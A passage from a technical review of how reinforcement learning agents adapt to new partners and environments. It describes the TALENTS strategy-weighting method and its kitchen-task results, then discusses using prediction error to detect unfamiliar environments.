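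w ← w × (the probability that this strategy gave the action)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w ← (1 − α) × w + α ÷ K

K is the number of strategies, and η sets how quickly the agent responds to evidence. If η is 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line, known as fixed share, returns a little weight to every strategy to allow for a probability α that the partner has just picked a strategy afresh. The agent then responds to the strategy with the largest weight.

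Suppose each of two strategies assigns a probability of 80% to its own typical action and 20% to the other's. The partner follows one strategy for ten actions, then switches. With Bayes' rule alone, the new strategy gains the larger weight only after 11 more actions, because the first ten cancel the old evidence. With fixed share and an α of 5%, it gains the larger weight after three.

In tests, the agent played with 12 artificial partners it had not trained with. The table shows average scores in four kitchen layouts after training with partners that had a wide range of preferences. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but doesn't group them by strategy. The last column shows scores for an agent trained directly with the original partners.

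| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with original partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS led clearly in two kitchens and negligibly in the ring. In the kitchen with the strictest division of labour, it lost to the simplest agent, probably because many of the generated partners were too unskilled for the pair to earn much reward during training. When a different partner took over halfway through an episode, a version without fixed share failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

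In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents, even though TALENTS had never trained on human play. People were therefore similar enough to the artificial players for the strategies TALENTS had learned to be useful.

If a partner uses a new strategy, TALENTS uses whichever known strategy best predicts the partner's actions. A mathematical guarantee limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of the closest known strategy, even if the closest one changes a few times. The guarantee does not extend to the team's score, since a new partner might move around the kitchen much like a familiar one and still need a different kind of help. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS can truly generalise only to partners who behave like those in its training data.

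### Can an agent detect an unfamiliar environment?

In the sledgehammer example, the robot can detect the problem from its prediction errors but not from its belief. If it believes it is holding the 1.5 kg bat, it expects a push to produce a change of 0.67 but observes 0.33. One error of that size could easily be noise, but the average error is still 0.33 after four pushes, and noise alone would rarely raise that average above 0.2.

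The belief doesn't show when every candidate fits the new environment poorly, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and only compare the candidates with one another. TALENTS has the same limitation, since its weights also add up to 1 and it has no option for "none of these".

Zintgraf and colleagues suggested using the errors of variBAD's decoder as a sign that the agent is out of distribution and needs more training, but did not test this. MIER also uses prediction errors. It sets aside a fifth of its data from the new environment and trains on relabelled transitions only if the model predicts the held-out data well enough. This check can keep the agent from relying on a bad model, but it does not show whether the environment is unfamiliar, because a model that has adapted successfully will pass even in an unfamiliar one.

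Meta-DT, Wang and colleagues' method for recorded data, uses decoder error to choose which part of its experience to give the policy. With the four-legged robot, choosing a part at random instead lowered the average return from 412 to 391. Each figure has a margin of error of about 11, so the gain from using decoder error is modest. The gain suggests that large errors can point to information missing from the embedding, but the test environments came from the same distribution as the training ones.

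Decoder error is an imperfect alarm. Errors are also large at the start of an episode in a familiar environment, before the agent has worked out which one it is in, so the agent would need to compare its errors with those that were normal at the same point in training episodes. Some errors also concern details that don't affect the best action, so the alarm could go off when the policy is working well.

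The agent may also be late to notice that the new environment differs from the training ones. In Lee and Chung's grid, an agent with an exact belief would know something was wrong once it had found all 18 training goal locations empty, but by then it would have spent much of its time searching in the wrong places.

The policy can still fail when prediction error is low. An embedding can fit an unfamiliar environment well even if the policy never learned to use that embedding, as with the steepest slopes in Perez and colleagues' work. An agent should therefore check both how well its embedding predicts what happens and how close that embedding is to those it trained on.
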